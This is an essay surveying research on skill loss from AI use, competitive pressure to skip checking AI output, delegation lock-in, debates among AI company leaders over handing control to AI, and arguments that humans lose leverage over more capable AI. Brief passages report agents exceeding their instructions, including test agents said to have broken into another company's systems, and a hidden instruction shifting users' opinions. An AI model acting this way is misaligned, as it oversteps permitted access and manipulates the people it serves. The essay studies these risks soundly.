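The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

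Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors in Poland, each of whom had already done at least 2,000 colonoscopies (Scientific American, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). The researchers examined 1,443 procedures done without AI, some in the three months before the doctors got an AI system and the rest in the three months after, when they had it only on some days. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. They apparently missed adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

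The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never got AI, so something else that changed during those months may have caused the fall. For example, the mix of patients matters a great deal, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they recorded. Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that studies like this one do not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

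Doctors this experienced are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. Another study found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI. Doctors who are used to waiting for the AI to mark something may search less carefully without it. If so, they kept their knowledge and might recover their old search habits quickly.

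Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

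| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well after AI as before it. They had lost no skill but had not reliably kept the gain. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The fall in Poland corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside that range. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths, but it suggests that a loss as large as the Polish one did not persist in Norway.

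Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be temporary. But some of the inexperienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, one of them only 14. They were also gaining general experience throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss.

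A Japanese study casts doubt on this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) compared 4,712 patients over three years at a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. The study's 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026), like the Polish doctors, kept using AI while researchers measured their unaided work, but their detection rate without it did not fall. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. The study covered a single hospital without random assignment, and three more years of experience may have offset some deskilling.

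Experts have lost skills after a much longer period of automation. Scientific American describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they no longer had it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study covers one group in one organisation, and the system did not use AI. But the accountants had handed over whole tasks, as people who use agents do, while the doctors still held the camera and examined every patient themselves.

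### Learners who get the answer from AI

Randomised experiments provide stronger evidence that people can fail to acquire a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study carried out at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two programming tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

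Developers with the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them. Developers with the assistant were not reliably faster, because some of them spent a lot of time writing questions for it. The result is somewhat more credible because it is unwelcome for a company that sells coding assistants.

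The quiz tested finding errors, reading code and understanding the concepts behind a library, which are skills people need to supervise AI. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code, partly because they expect details such as syntax to matter less as AI improves. The developers therefore did worse at the part of programming that people are expected to keep doing.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, found a similar pattern among nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school. The experiment took up four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Pupils practised with their notes and textbook, and some also had GPT-4. They then took an exam without AI.

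Pupils with an ordinary chatbot got practice grades 48% higher than those without AI, but their exam grades were 17% lower. Many had used the chatbot to get through the practice problems without learning to solve them. They also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, so they would have been unlikely to correct this by themselves.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) looked at effort as well as skill. In three trials with 1,222 American adults, people solved fraction problems or answered questions about a text, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Near the end of the roughly 15-minute session, the researchers removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants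 could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

| Trial | Final problems solved by the AI group | Solved by those who never had AI | Skipped by the AI group | Skipped by those who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying, so the test excluded about 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it. This left more weak participants in the AI group. The second trial instead tested everyone on problems they solved without AI, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6. The smaller gap is still statistically significant, but the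 difference in skipping is not.

Forgetting can't explain the gap, since people don't forget how to multiply fractions in 15 minutes. Part of the gap must come from practice, because the people without AI had just worked through similar problems. Another part may come from effort, though the extra skipping could explain at most about half of the gap in problems solved in each trial. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before. The experiments can't show whether this effect lasts even until the next day, but if it does last, people would avoid the practice that keeps up their skill, which would reduce p in the model.

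### People who learned while using AI

Some people in these experiments used AI and learned as much as those who worked without it. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns. In three patterns, developers asked conceptual questions, asked for explanations along with the code, or generated code and then asked about it. The average quiz scores for these patterns ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, developers left the coding to the AI from the start, came to do so by the second task, or had it find and fix their errors. The average scores for these patterns ranged from 24% to 39%.

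Each side had 12 developers, and those who looked for understanding averaged about 70%, slightly more than the group without AI. One pattern contained only two people, though. The developers also chose how they worked, so the more capable or curious ones may simply have asked better questions.

The same caution applies to the second of Liu and colleagues' trials. People who said they had used AI mainly for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who used it for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had access to it. But those who had access and said they had not used it solved 89%. Not using AI can't by itself have taught them fractions, so more motivated people had probably chosen to do without it.

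Bastani and colleagues avoided this difficulty by randomly giving some pupils an AI tutor instructed to guide them with hints in order to protect their learning. These pupils' practice grades were 127% higher than those of pupils without AI. The loss in the exam largely disappeared, and they did about as well as pupils who had never used AI. This is good evidence that a tool's design can prevent harm. It also shows that assisted work can be a poor measure of learning, because the large improvement in practice did not lead to a better exam result.

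AI has helped other learners. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) randomly assigned 274 people working on algebra or statistics to get no help, help written by human tutors, or help written by ChatGPT. Those who got ChatGPT's help learned more than those who got none.

Inexperienced staff can also keep what they learn while working with AI. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied customer-support agents whose software suggested replies during conversations. The software increased the number of problems they resolved by about 15%, and less experienced agents gained most. When it failed unexpectedly, agents who had used it for some time still handled conversations faster than they had before getting it. The suggestions apparently worked as examples of how to help a customer, and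 agents saw the customer's response straight away.

However, Shen and Tamkin cite two studies in which such gains disappeared. Consultants without a technical background could do data science with AI but not without it afterwards, and people who wrote better posts and emails with AI later wrote no better without it. They were no worse than before, but they had not acquired the skill their work with AI seemed to show.

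Professional Go players are the most encouraging case. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Players' decisions improved markedly after programs became stronger than people in 2016. Players also made more new moves, and these were better than earlier new moves had been.

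Some players may have memorised the programs' usual openings, but that can't easily explain good moves that were new. The conditions were unusually favourable, though, because professionals study with AI and then play without it. They can compare each move with the program's choice afterwards, and they lose games if they haven't understood what they studied. Few employees regularly have to prove that they can work without AI.

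### Skills that people may no longer need

Some deskilling would do little harm. If an AI system is always available during colonoscopies, patients may benefit even if doctors become worse without it. Sánchez describes a 685-patient randomised trial in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Suppose AI raises detection by 14 points when it is on, and getting used to it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off. Doctors would then find adenomas in more patients overall as long as they had AI in more than 30% of procedures.

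But a doctor who directs the examination also has to notice what the system misses. Sánchez cites experiments in which readers of medical images became much less accurate when the AI had missed a cancer or made a wrong suggestion. When an AI's error rate is below a break-even rate, people make its results worse by overruling it. Losing skill raises that break-even rate, so people would have reason to defer more often, even where they could once have improved the results.

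People can more safely do without a skill when something other than the AI can check the work. Mathematicians don't need to read millions of lines of Lean, for example, though they still need to know enough to choose the theorem and check its statement.

Experts can choose which of their skills to give up, but it is harder to say what a beginner can skip. An adult with a calculator may never need to add fractions by hand again. But Liu and colleagues point out that children need fractions to learn algebra, and a pupil who has not reached algebra can't judge whether fractions are safe to skip.

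### How long researchers have followed people

Most of the experiments are too short to test Bainbridge's argument, which is about years of disuse:

| Study | Time with AI or automation | When people worked without it |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Less than 15 minutes | Immediately afterwards |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately afterwards |
| Bastani and colleagues | Part of four 90-minute sessions | In the same sessions |
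| Budzyń and colleagues | Three months | On other days in the same period |
| Pedersen and colleagues | About 100 procedures or more for most doctors | On average four to six months later |
| Okumura and colleagues | Three years | In other rooms in the same period |
| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues | More than a decade, without AI | When they no longer had the system |

The randomised experiments all involved people who were learning or practising for a few hours at most, so they show how someone might fail to acquire a skill. The evidence on experts covers longer periods but is observational and inconsistent. None of these studies included people who had spent years handing whole projects to AI agents.

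Researchers know just as little about training people with AI from the start. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. Trainees and less experienced doctors found more adenomas when they used AI, but the trials do not establish whether they become more competent at working without it, which the review calls the priority question for future research.

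It may also become difficult to find people who work without AI to compare with those who use it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the developers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did after the researchers gave stricter instructions. They solved the problem only by switching recruitment platforms and recording participants' screens.

### What might protect skill

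Giving explanations or hints instead of answers has the best support, because Bastani and colleagues tested it in a randomized experiment. In the model, this would make some assisted work count as practice. If a quarter of assisted work counted, the skill of someone who did only a tenth of their work unaided would settle at 0.49 instead of 0.18.

It is hard to get people to use AI this way. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, 61% of those with AI used it mainly to get answers, although they earned nothing extra for correct ones. A school can give pupils an AI tutor that withholds the solution, but the pupils may have another chatbot on their phones. Employers usually want the finished work more than they want the employee to learn. Agents make it even easier to skip the explanation. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chatbots do, because people who use a chatbot at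 least have to work out what to ask.

Another proposal is that people should attempt a problem before they consult AI. Sánchez recommends that doctors form their own hypothesis first, but notes that nobody has tested whether this preserves their reasoning. The closest evidence comes from an MIT essay-writing study, described in *ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills* (Chow, 2025). It divided 54 people into groups that wrote with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, and some of them switched in a later session. According to the study's abstract, quoted in the blog post *Seriously?*, people who first wrote unaided and then used ChatGPT had higher recall. However, only 18 people took part in that session, and remembering an essay doesn't show that someone can write a good one.

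Regular unaided work is the oldest remedy. Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted them to teach general problem-solving strategies. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar proposal for people who oversee agents.

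The colonoscopy studies give mixed evidence on whether regular work without AI is enough to preserve skill. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they still did many procedures without AI, while the Japanese doctors also alternated and did not get worse. The Polish doctors may mainly have become less attentive, in which case more days without AI would help only if they searched carefully on those days. Go players have to stay attentive when they play without AI because they face opponents. In a trial Sánchez cites, doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's mistaken advice, so telling people about the risk is unlikely to be enough.

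Unaided practice also reduces output. In the model, increasing unaided work from half a day a week to a full day raises the level at which a person's skill settles from 0.18 to 0.33. But if an agent lets an engineer build software ten times as fast, as the OpenAI team estimated, an engineer who has been using it all week would lose 18% of their output by writing code by hand every Friday.

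## Why people hand over direction and who receives it

A firm that gives its engineers a day a week to work without AI has to compete with firms that don't. A firm that checks its agents' work faces the same pressure, because reading the work takes time and customers seldom see whether anyone did it. A firm that skips the checking can deliver sooner or charge less. Competition can therefore lead people to give up direction they would have preferred to keep.

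### Two firms that choose whether to check

Suppose two firms sell similar software written by AI, and each decides whether to check it before selling it. The profits are invented for illustration:

| | Firm B checks | Firm B skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A checks | 5 each | A earns 2, B earns 7 |
| Firm A skips | A earns 7, B earns 2 | 3 each |

If B checks, A earns 7 by skipping and 5 by checking. If B skips, A earns 3 by skipping and 2 by checking. Whatever B does, A earns more by skipping, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both skip and earn 3, although each would have earned 5 if both had checked.

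A penalty of more than 2 for skipping would make checking the better choice in every case. With a penalty of 1.5, only one of the firms would check, because skipping would still be the better choice against a rival that checks. Firms that compete repeatedly could also keep each other checking, if each checks only as long as the other does. A firm that skips then gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later round, so checking is the better choice if there is always at least an even chance of another round. But each firm has to be able to see whether the other is checking, which is difficult because unchecked code looks much like checked code.

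The result depends on the 7, which is only realistic if customers can't tell the difference. If they could, a firm that was alone in skipping checks might lose business. So the pressure to skip should be weaker where mistakes show up quickly, as when an app crashes, than where they surface years later. Firms can also have reasons to check less even when they have no rivals. The OpenAI team cut back on human approval because waiting for it had become the main delay.

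### How delegation becomes hard to reverse

In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Angjelin Hila of the University of Texas at Austin applies the same game to everyone who uses AI. Hila starts from five strategies:

- reflective augmentation: argue with the output, and accept a conclusion only after working through the reasons for it
- collaborative synthesis: set the goals and constraints, then refine drafts with the AI over several rounds
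- supervisory verification: audit the output before using it
- selective offloading: switch among the other four according to how much an error would cost
- instrumental delegation: accept the output unless an error is obvious

People move between these strategies depending on how much they trust the AI, how many errors they notice and how tiresome they find checking. Hila expects most to settle into one of three habits. Those who want to understand things delegate more as their trust grows and pull back when they find errors. Those who start out wary end up checking whatever matters most. Those who mainly want output accept nearly all of it and rarely look for errors, so they find few reasons to start checking. The Claude Code users who wrote standing rules to approve almost any command fit this third group, though users who reject many plans but few individual actions look more like selective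 offloaders.

For society as a whole, Hila ranks the payoffs in the same order as in the table above. One person's careful checking barely makes what everyone else reads more reliable, and it takes that person time. Hila describes three possible outcomes. In "delegation lock-in", careful users also start accepting output unchecked, because they would otherwise fall behind the majority. In "stratified assurance", a stubborn minority keeps checking. In "high-integrity provenance", institutions make people disclose their use of AI and record where claims came from, and enforce this with audits and penalties.

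Hila adapts an equation for lock-in from the economist Brian Arthur:

U = P(n)/C + rn

U is what delegating is worth to one user, n is how many people delegate, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort it takes, and r is the benefit of doing what everyone else does, such as having shared tools. Suppose that n is a share from 0 to 1, C is 1, r is 3, and quality falls from 4 to 2 as more people delegate. Delegating is then worth 4 to the first person who does it and 2 + 3 = 5 once everybody does, so it becomes more attractive even though the results are half as good.

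This shows that lock-in is possible, but Hila offers no data that it is happening. The model has no matching equation for people who check, so we can't use it to work out when people would be better off going back to checking. Quality also need not fall if AI improves faster than people's checking gets worse. Hila thinks small groups have the best chance of avoiding the trap, because their members can talk and agree on rules.

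### How long people and AI work best together

Competition would threaten human direction much less if people kept improving the results, since a firm that dropped them would lose out. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit expects each field to pass through up to three periods. In the human period, people outperform AI. In the "cyborg" period, people and AI together outperform either alone. In the AI period, AI outperforms people, and adding them makes no difference or makes the result worse. One way to tell the last two periods apart is to imagine a project with a $1,000 budget. The field has reached the AI period if moving any of that money from AI to people would make the result worse.

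Kulveit puts chess and Go in the AI period. Some fields may never reach that period, and others may skip the joint period. Fields change at different times, so the order in which they change matters. If AI improves people's ability to coordinate before it takes over AI research, people will be better prepared for what that research produces.

People disagree about how long the joint period will last. Some expect it to be short because they think AI will improve so fast that it soon surpasses its human partners. Others point out that AI's abilities are very uneven, so people may be needed to fill the gaps for some time. Even in chess, people dispute whether a person still helps an engine. A person doesn't have to weaken the engine, because they can always play the move it recommends, but they have to know when to do so, and the experiments on overruling AI suggest that many people don't. Even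 if a person still adds something in correspondence chess, spending the same money on hardware might add more.

In chess, the best human-engine teams at least kept pace with engines alone for about ten years after the first such match in 1998. Programming seems to be changing faster. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Employment has changed more slowly. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that people who expected AI to displace humans would have predicted much more joblessness from systems as capable as today's. Either people are still useful in ways that tests of AI don't capture, or firms are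 slow to reorganise.

As Kulveit acknowledges, people would still supply preferences and feedback even in the AI period, and it's unclear whether that counts as joint work under the scheme. The $1,000 test measures added value, so it can show when people stop improving the result, but not when they stop choosing what the result is for.

### The employer, the developer, the AI and the market

When someone stops making a decision, it often passes to whoever pays for the work. A programmer who writes code by hand makes hundreds of choices that a manager never sees, and can object to a bad instruction. If the manager gives the specification to an agent instead, there is no programmer to object. A customer can put similar pressure on a supplier. In February 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from government contracts because the company would not let the government use its AI for domestic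 surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that other AI companies, notably OpenAI, quickly offered their services. A client with other suppliers can therefore get around one company's limits, although few clients are as powerful as a government.

The same dispute shows that developers make decisions too, since Anthropic had ruled out two uses for all its customers. Most of a developer's influence is less visible. When Anthropic changed a default in Claude Code, many programmers stopped approving individual actions, though they had not each chosen to. In the writing experiments, a hidden instruction shifted users' opinions. Hila adds that developers earn more when people use AI more, so they may profit from making output seem trustworthy rather than easy to check.

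Critics raised a political version of this worry when the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, acknowledged consulting AI. Some said they "didn't vote for ChatGPT", and an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025) objected that voters had never agreed to hand policy to a privately developed tool. But consulting a tool doesn't show that it decided anything, and a prime minister can ignore its advice as easily as an official's.

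The AI itself might also receive direction, by acting on aims that nobody gave it. To take over direction fully, it would have to pursue a goal of its own across many tasks. Agents repeatedly exceeded their instructions in 2026, and The Harvard Crimson mentions a group of OpenAI test agents that broke into another company's systems in July. Exceeding instructions is weak evidence of such a goal, because an agent can use forbidden means to reach a goal that somebody else set. The more autonomous agents that Kim and colleagues studied also introduced very few requirements of their own.

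An agent can also settle a question without having any aim. For example, Bun's new limit on long file names came from a temporary value that an agent left in place, and nobody chose it. As agents do more of the work, more of a product's features will probably come about this way.

Finally, there are outcomes that nobody chose, such as the market full of unchecked software that neither firm in the game wanted. Expectations can also lead to such outcomes. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone building AI at one of the big companies, who expected AI to end up ruling over people. The person said this was "not my preferred outcome", but that superintelligence was something "which we cannot stop at this point". If every company believes that its rivals will carry on regardless, each has a reason to carry on too, which helps make the belief true.

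Companies do sometimes hold back alone. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Landymore (2026) reports both steps in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. A delay of weeks sets a leading company back far less than a delay of years would, so this is limited evidence that companies can resist the pressure.

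One can find out who has received a decision by changing one party at a time, as in the replacement tests described earlier. If a different client would have got a different product, the client is directing the work. If the same client would have got a different product from another company's model, the developer or the model is directing some of it. If no such change makes a difference, competition has probably determined the outcome.

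### Whether the human is "the only one steering"

*Cyborgism*, a 2023 essay on AI safety research, proposes a partnership in which the human is in control because they are "the only one steering". The argument relies on how language models behave before developers tune them to follow instructions. At that stage, a model has only learned to predict text. It pursues no goal of its own and will continue almost any passage in almost any direction.

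A program called Loom lets a person generate several continuations of a text with a model, pick one, and branch again from there, pruning branches that go off track. The person supplies the purpose and keeps track of it, while the model supplies knowledge and unexpected ideas. The essay contrasts this with a "genie", an AI that takes an order and carries it out on its own, which is a fair description of today's agents.

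One sympathetic reader objected that the claim is false unless it is qualified, because the model also does some of the steering each time it writes. Someone who chooses among four continuations at each of 50 points supplies up to 100 bits, which is a lot of influence, but they are picking from what the model offers. If the idea they would have liked best appears in one continuation in 1,000, they have about a 0.4% chance of seeing it at any one point, and would have to read nearly 3,000 continuations for a 95% chance. They could type the idea in themselves only if they had already thought of it.

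The objection is right, even if the model wants nothing, because the options it offers can still limit what people choose. The person may still be the only one with a goal, but *Cyborgism* makes clear that this holds only for untuned models. It warns that after tuning, everything passes through "the preferences and biases" of a more goal-directed system. Most people now use tuned models, so the claim doesn't describe their situation. The people in the autocomplete experiments felt in control while the suggestions were changing what they wrote about.

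### Buterin's steering wheel

In a 2025 essay on his website, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed using AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel. People don't have enough attention to make every decision in a complicated system, but Buterin doesn't want to put a single AI in charge either. Under his proposal, AIs do most of the work, and a small amount of careful human judgement determines which AIs to follow.

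One of his examples is dividing money among open-source projects according to how much each has contributed to the others, which takes thousands of comparisons. Anyone can enter an AI that answers all of them. A human jury carefully answers a small sample, and the system gives the most weight to the AIs that agree best with the jury. If the jury answers 100 yes-or-no questions out of 10,000, it supplies at most 100 bits of information, but its answers determine how much weight each AI gets on the other 9,900.

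For this to work, the jurors have to reach their answers without AI, because otherwise the AIs would partly be judged against their own output. The jurors also need to know enough to answer well, which they may not if they have stopped doing such work themselves. People who enter an AI must not know in advance which questions the jury will answer, or they could make it accurate on those alone. The AIs also have to differ from one another, since choosing among near copies of one model gives the jury little influence. In *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin has since criticised plans to automate everything with copies of the same system (Buterin, 2026).

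Even a good jury will miss rare errors. If an AI makes a disastrous mistake on one question in 1,000, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none of those questions. According to HODL FM, Buterin accepts that people will never verify everything themselves and wants software to do more of the verifying. Whoever writes the questions may also have more influence than the whole jury, because a jury asked which project contributed more can't answer that the money should go to something else.

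The proposal's great advantage is that it makes checking take little effort. In the game between two firms, suppose checking took so little effort that a firm skipping it alone earned 4.5 instead of 7. Each firm would then prefer to check as long as the other did. Both could still keep skipping if they started that way, but an agreement to check would hold without penalties.

### The dispute among AI companies in November 2026

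So far, people have given up direction without fully intending to. In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever give it up deliberately.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 25, cites sources who described a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. On this view, people would be unreasonable, and perhaps morally wrong, to keep control once AI has proved better than they are at curing diseases or averting disasters. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should let the cars drive if they prove safer.

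Mills also collected past remarks by Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei argued for handing "life-critical" decisions to AI, though he said society would need time to adapt. In a 2024 essay, he imagined an economy where AI systems might distribute resources according to what they judged worth rewarding in humans, perhaps based on human values. But he had also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

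Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted humans to surrender their free will. He wrote that handing governance to AI would be "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). He had a "mixed" view of letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought this could save many lives, but that some uses might have to slow down or stop to give people time to adapt to job losses, and that AI should not build its successors too autonomously. He also said that AI must remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its report.

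Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "I want people to have the agency over the future" and, like Amodei, called a handover a "terrible idea". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman said these limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable.

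Ball worries more about resignation than enthusiasm. He says many people in the industry share a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. Most of them believe this because they think it is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy," he told his audience at Harvard. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), the published version of the lecture, notes that these views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. Elon Musk repeated his long-held prediction that superintelligence will make people "like pet Labradors", though he has also backed technology to connect human brains to computers so that people can keep up.

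Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed. Amodei has denied supporting a handover to AI, but Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that such support is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, which is best treated as a rough guess.

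All of these people work for or write about companies that compete to sell AI that does more by itself, and their stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests. Amodei, Altman and Wang all say they oppose letting AI govern society, and Amodei's and Altman's companies both sell agents that complete long tasks unaided. Much therefore depends on whether Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks can be maintained in practice. The distinction is clear enough for a self-driving car, because the passenger still chooses the destination. It is much less clear for an AI that distributes resources, since deciding who gets what is much of what governments do. Even where the distinction is clear, a government that relied on AI for most of its analysis could keep the right to decide but have little basis for disagreeing with the AI, like the uninformed boss who approves whatever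 the subordinate proposes.

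## Whether humans keep leverage when AI no longer needs them

People who have given up direction might still be safe if AI systems needed something that only people could provide. That would give people leverage, meaning they could withhold something the other party needs or make it worse off. Mohseni (2026) collects several versions of this hope in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* and argues that none will hold once AI is far more capable than people.

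### Reasons to expect that people will do well

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but thinks comparative advantage could still leave most people with well-paid work. Suppose some computing power can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 an hour as an electrical engineer, using it for medicine would give up $1,000 of value an hour, so it makes sense to hire the human doctor even though the AI is five times as productive in that job.

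This works only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Computing power could be that limit because human brains don't use it, but energy and land could not, because people need them too. Horses were still good at pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but the city land and human effort used to keep them had become more valuable elsewhere. In a 2026 repost of the essay, Smith stresses this condition and calls for limits on data centres, so that AI doesn't take too much of the land and energy people need.

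*On comparative advantage and AGI* objects that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or wages above subsistence. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks while wages collapse. In the doctor example, if the land and energy that support the doctor for that hour were worth $300 to a data centre, the data centre could outbid the doctor for them, even though the doctor would still have a comparative advantage in medicine.

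Sam Altman expects people's care for other people to give them a lasting advantage over AI. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks AI will stay subordinate however intelligent it becomes, because people set its goals. The economist Robin Hanson thinks people could live on income from what they own if all parties accept the same law. Mohseni reads all three views as hopes that people will do well whatever the AI cares about. That is a little unfair to LeCun, since an AI that reliably pursued the goals people set would already be aligned with whoever set them.

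### Mohseni's argument

The argument concerns mutualism, a relationship that benefits both partners:

- The relationship is a mutualism only while people are better off than they were before AI.
- People are better off only if they have enough leverage over the AI or the AI is sufficiently aligned with them.
- As AI becomes more capable, people lose that leverage. From then on, mutualism lasts only while the AI stays sufficiently aligned.
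- The AI stays sufficiently aligned only while misaligned variants reliably suffer for it, for example because developers retire them or customers leave them. So mutualism lasts only while that continues.

Mutualism, by definition, requires that people be better off. The need for leverage or alignment follows from Mohseni's model, and the need for penalties also follows, given an assumption about how AI variants spread. The loss of leverage is an assumption, and it is the easiest part to dispute because people still build and maintain the mines, chip factories and power stations that AI relies on, however much code agents write. Mohseni expects this dependence to end if AI can do all human work and robots can run the whole supply chain for computing.

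The need for human work might never end if new tasks for people keep appearing, as Mohseni acknowledges. Smith points out that nearly everyone once farmed, and that people now do a far wider range of jobs despite centuries of automation. But Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, note that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move on to more complex ones. An AI that learned new kinds of work as quickly as people do could take the new tasks too. Demand for human company may last longer, since by definition an AI can't supply it, but the customers would be other people, who would need another source of income to pay for it.

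### What people had before AI and what they get if bargaining fails

Mohseni models the relationship as a bargain over one unit of resources. The AI has preferences only in the sense that it behaves as if it pursued goals. People who receive a share x of the resources get a payoff of

1 − e^(−sx)

where s is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, people have all the resources and s is 1, so their payoff is about 0.63. AI raises s, so they then need less to do equally well. If s is 10, a tenth of the resources is enough, because 10 × 0.1 = 1.

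If bargaining fails, people don't return to their earlier payoff of 0.63, because the AI still exists and may outbid them for land, energy and materials, or take these by force. Suppose they would lose half of that payoff, leaving 0.32. Neither side will accept less than it would get from a breakdown, but bargaining guarantees no more than that. People would therefore accept a deal worth 0.40. The deal would be peaceful and both sides might prefer it to a breakdown, but people would be much worse off than before AI. Similarly, a shopkeeper may be better off paying a gang for protection than refusing, but would be better off still if the gang had never existed.

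### When exchange is enough

Suppose the AI cares nothing for people and gives them resources only to keep their labour and institutions going. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without them. A share that is good for both sides then exists only if

θ < 1 − max(a, b)

where a is the share people need to match their earlier payoff and b is the share that sustains their labour.

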